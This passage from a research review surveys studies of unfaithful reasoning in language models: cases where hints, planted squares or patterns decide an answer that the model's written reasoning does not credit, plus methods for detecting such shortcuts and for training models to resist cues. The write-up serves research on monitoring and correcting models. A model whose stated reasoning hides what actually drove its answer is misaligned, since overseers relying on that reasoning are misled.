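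Models trained to reason at length mention such cues more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) repeated the black-square test and found that reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google mentioned the square 17%, 25% and 35% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without such training. In one response, Qwen's analysis favored (A), but the model chose (C) because the format of the examples pointed to it. That choice may have been reasonable, because the square had marked the right answer in every demonstration and the prompt's author might have meant it as a guide.

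### Whether longer reasoning helps

*Inverse scaling* can also mean that a model gets worse as it reasons longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that recent models had largely solved Hindsight Neglect, but it also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning often lowered accuracy.

In one task, a model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, using habits such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Without demonstrations, Claude Opus 4's error rose as its reasoning budget increased, and its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with larger budgets, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend.

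Adding 8 or 16 demonstrations, each giving a student's habits and true grade, reduced every model's error. With these demonstrations, Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to study hours at every reasoning budget. The written reasoning suggests that models based their predictions on the grades of the most similar students in the demonstrations, much like the copying from similar demonstrations that Zhao, Fu and colleagues proposed.

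These demonstrations came from randomly chosen students, so they reflected how habits and grades are really related. If the experimenters had picked students whose sleep predicted their grades as well as their study hours did, the demonstrations could not have corrected the mistake. The result shows that representative demonstrations help, but not how a reasoning model handles demonstrations that also fit a wrong rule.

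Irrelevant text in the question can also lower accuracy. In a second task, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% without reasoning to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, while o3's accuracy changed little across reasoning budgets. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was 70% accurate in its shortest responses and 30% accurate in its longest responses to the same questions.

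The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes. A response may be long because the model has already gone wrong, and R1's accuracy did not fall this way when the experimenters set the reasoning budget. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also compared shorter and longer responses to the same question, so the same caution applies. Longer responses were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested when the context contained misleading material, but more accurate on two of the benchmarks when it did not.

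By contrast, *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias towards completing repeated visual patterns in which one element had changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated in its reasoning that one altered card was about 118% of the usual width, close to the true 120%, and then answered 100% because that fitted the pattern.

### When the written steps don't determine the answer

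A model may also write reasoning that has little effect on its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this develops in small transformers trained on arithmetic examples, each with a question, one intermediate step and an answer. In one experiment, they corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the intermediate steps. The model first learned to calculate the answer from the written step, which gave about 90% accuracy. With more training, it learned to do so directly from the question and ignore the step, which raised accuracy to about 99%.

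They then tested whether shortcuts make this worse, using problems of the form

$$(a - b) \times c \;\rightarrow\; d \times c \;\rightarrow\; o,$$

where $d$ is the result of the subtraction, $o$ is the answer, and every number is a remainder after division by 38. The problems with a shortcut were those in which $c$ was 0, 2 or 19. If $c$ is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever $d$ is. Wang, Alazali and Zhong replaced $d$ with a random number and checked whether the model's answer changed. They concluded that models relied less on the written step when a shortcut was available. (Their main text says that answers stayed the same less often on these problems, but their definitions and other measures imply the reverse.)

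However, the comparison doesn't establish that shortcuts made the model ignore its reasoning, because the arithmetic alone would produce a large difference. Replacing $d$ at random leaves the correct value of $d \times c$ unchanged every time if $c$ is 0, half the time if $c$ is 19, and one time in 19 if $c$ is 2. A model that always used the written step would therefore keep the same answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut problems, but 8% of the time on the full test set.

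Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tried to detect responses in which a hint had settled the answer before the reasoning did. They began each math or coding problem by stating that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, and that value was always correct. They cut off the model's reasoning after each step, made it answer, and measured the entropy of its probabilities for the possible continuations. The entropy is close to zero once the model has settled on an answer.

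A response counted as a shortcut if the model solved the problem with the hint and failed without it. The model tended to become confident early in shortcut responses and more gradually in the others. In two Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the measure ranked a random shortcut response above a random faithful one 78% and 80% of the time on math, and 64% and 71% on code, compared with 50% for guessing.

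Since the hint was always right, this test doesn't show how well the measure detects reliance on wrong cues. Some responses may also be misclassified, because a model that solves a problem on half its attempts may fail without the hint by chance, even if it didn't rely on the hint when it succeeded.

### Training on the output or the internal state

Consistency training tries to prevent the problem by training a model to answer alike with and without a cue. Chua and colleagues' version works on the model's output:

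1. Give the model a question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the version with the cue.

Training minimizes $-\log P(r \mid x')$, where $r$ is the recorded response and $x'$ is the question with the cue. The targets are the model's own responses, so the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

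Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with only one type of cue, a user's suggestion about the answer, and tested it on other types. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the share of answers that chose the suggested wrong option. The control model was fine-tuned the same way but without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
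| Test question demonstrated with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 34 | 33 | 25 |

Training on a user's suggestion also reduced the influence of cues in demonstrations, which is useful because a developer can't anticipate every cue. But more than half of the improvement on the black-square cue also appeared in the control, so that part didn't depend on training with cues. Consistency training also didn't make GPT-3.5's answers more stable when Chua and colleagues paraphrased the questions.

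Activation-level training compares the model's internal states instead. Let $h_{\ell,t}(x')$ be the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ when the prompt contains the cue, and let $h^0_{\ell,t}(x)$ be the original model's state at the same token without it. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell,t} \left\| h_{\ell,t}(x') - h^0_{\ell,t}(x) \right\|^2$$

over the tokens that follow the cue, which are the same in both prompts. If the states match, the model goes on to answer as though the cue were absent. A related method matches the attention patterns instead of the states.

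A fourth method, rate matching, samples many answers and uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter equally often with and without the cue. If $\hat{p}$ and $p$ are the shares of answers that give this letter with and without the cue, each answer to the cued question earns the reward

$$-(\hat{p} - p)(y - \hat{p}),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer gives the suggested letter and 0 otherwise. For example, if the cue raises the share from 30% to 80%, answers with that letter earn −0.1 and the others earn +0.4.

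### Four methods on the same data

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared all four methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. They then tested it on new questions with that cue and five others, including wrong few-shot examples and planted squares. The models answered with a letter, without reasoning first.

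Gupta and colleagues measured how often a wrong cue changed an answer the model had got right without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points this rate fell in Llama.

| Method | Cue used in training | Average of five other cues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 20.4 | Less than 0.1 |
| Activations | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Attention patterns | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| Rate matching | 51.3 | 23.3 |

Output training transferred to other cues in GPT-3.5 but not in Llama. The cause of the difference isn't clear, because the two studies used different models and amounts of training data, and GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning.

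Label bias can also make training look more effective than it is. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on 54% of the questions that had no cue. A model that strongly prefers D will seem to resist cues that point to other letters. When Gupta and colleagues controlled for this preference, rate matching reduced the influence of the five other cues on Gemma by about as much as output training did. On Llama, rate matching still reduced it by clearly more than output training did under the same control.

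### Correct cues lose influence too

All the methods made models less responsive to correct cues as well as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. The two drops were almost equal, with the drop for correct suggestions ranging from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger.

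The training objective explains why. Let $p_0(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ without a cue. Output training fully meets its objective when

$$P(a \mid q, \text{cue}) = p_0(a \mid q)$$

for every cue. The correct answer doesn't appear in this equation, so a model can satisfy it by ignoring all cues, and learning which ones to trust would not improve its score.

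Training can even push the model toward wrong answers. Of the 1,213 suggestions used in training, 239 were correct. For 144 of those 239, Gemma's answer without the cue, which was the training target, disagreed with the suggestion and was therefore wrong.

A cue that is often correct should affect the answer. Suppose that a question has $K$ options and the suggestion $c$ is right with probability $r$, with errors spread evenly over the other options. Bayes' rule then gives

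$$P(a \mid q, c) \propto p_0(a \mid q) \times \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a = c, \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Say a model gives option A a probability of 40% and B, C and D 20% each. If someone who is right 80% of the time suggests B, the probability of B should rise to 75%. Consistency training would keep it at 20%. The two probabilities agree only when the person's accuracy $r$ is $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options, which is no better than choosing at random.

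About 20% of the suggestions in the training data were correct, close to the 25% expected from random choices among four options, so it was reasonable for the model to learn to ignore them. This becomes a problem when people use the model in a setting where suggestions are more reliable.

Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of targets that took correctness into account, but neither solved the problem. One kind was sampled from the Bayesian formula with $r = 0.8$. The other used the correct labels to keep right targets, and to correct wrong ones when the suggestion was right. On Gemma, both preserved more of the influence of correct cues than ordinary output training did, but they also removed less of the influence of wrong ones. To follow only correct suggestions, a model must be able to tell which ones are correct, and it may not be able to do so on questions it gets wrong by itself.

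A more direct approach is to reward correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), Qian Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time. According to Gupta and colleagues, who cite the paper, the resulting models kept their performance when the cue was correct.

### Cues after the answer options

Training also worked much less well when the cue appeared somewhere other than before the question, where every training cue had been. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention methods reduced how often both models followed wrong cues by less than a tenth. Output training made Llama more likely to follow wrong cues in that position than it was before training. Rate matching on Llama depended least on the cue's position.

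Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates before and after the options, activation training removed 82% of wrong-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. The difference was therefore not simply due to late cues being stronger.

This may have to do with the order in which a language model processes text. A cue at the start can affect the model's internal state at every later token, including those in the question and the options, while a cue at the end can affect only the few tokens after it. Training with early cues may therefore teach the model to suppress effects that late cues don't produce. When Gupta and colleagues varied the cue's position during output training, the method also worked for cues at the end. On Llama, though, varying the position halved the improvement for cues at the start.

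### The attention heads that carry cues

Gupta and colleagues examined a small group of attention heads to see what training had changed. Reader heads attend from the answer position to the letter the cue suggests, and writer heads carry much of the cue's effect to the answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), by the same authors, reports that these heads already exist after pretraining and that a small amount of training as an assistant brings them into use in chat prompts.

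A final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential in the two public training pipelines this second paper examined. Swapping attention in six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage moved each version most of the way towards the other's response to a suggested answer. Further training can therefore make a model more responsive to cues without making it larger. The evidence comes from one pair of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in each pipeline, and from small sets of questions.

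Models still used these heads after consistency training. When a cue still caused an error, Gupta and colleagues replaced the heads' activity with their activity on the same prompt without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

This result covers only the remaining errors, most of which involved cues that the models hadn't trained on. In those errors, the cue still changed the answer, so its effect must have reached the answer somehow. To find out how the models came to resist the other cues, Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For the activation and attention methods, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers.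 Copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to reduce how much of the cue's effect reaches the heads, while leaving the heads able to pass on what still reaches them.

The comparison covers only two small models, one type of cue in training, and multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't test whether the trained models can still learn an unfamiliar task from demonstrations. They might be worse at it, because consistency training rewards a model for ignoring parts of its prompt, whereas symbol tuning, described earlier, improved such learning by making models rely more on demonstrations. An experimenter could check this by giving the trained models demonstrations labeled "foo" and "bar".
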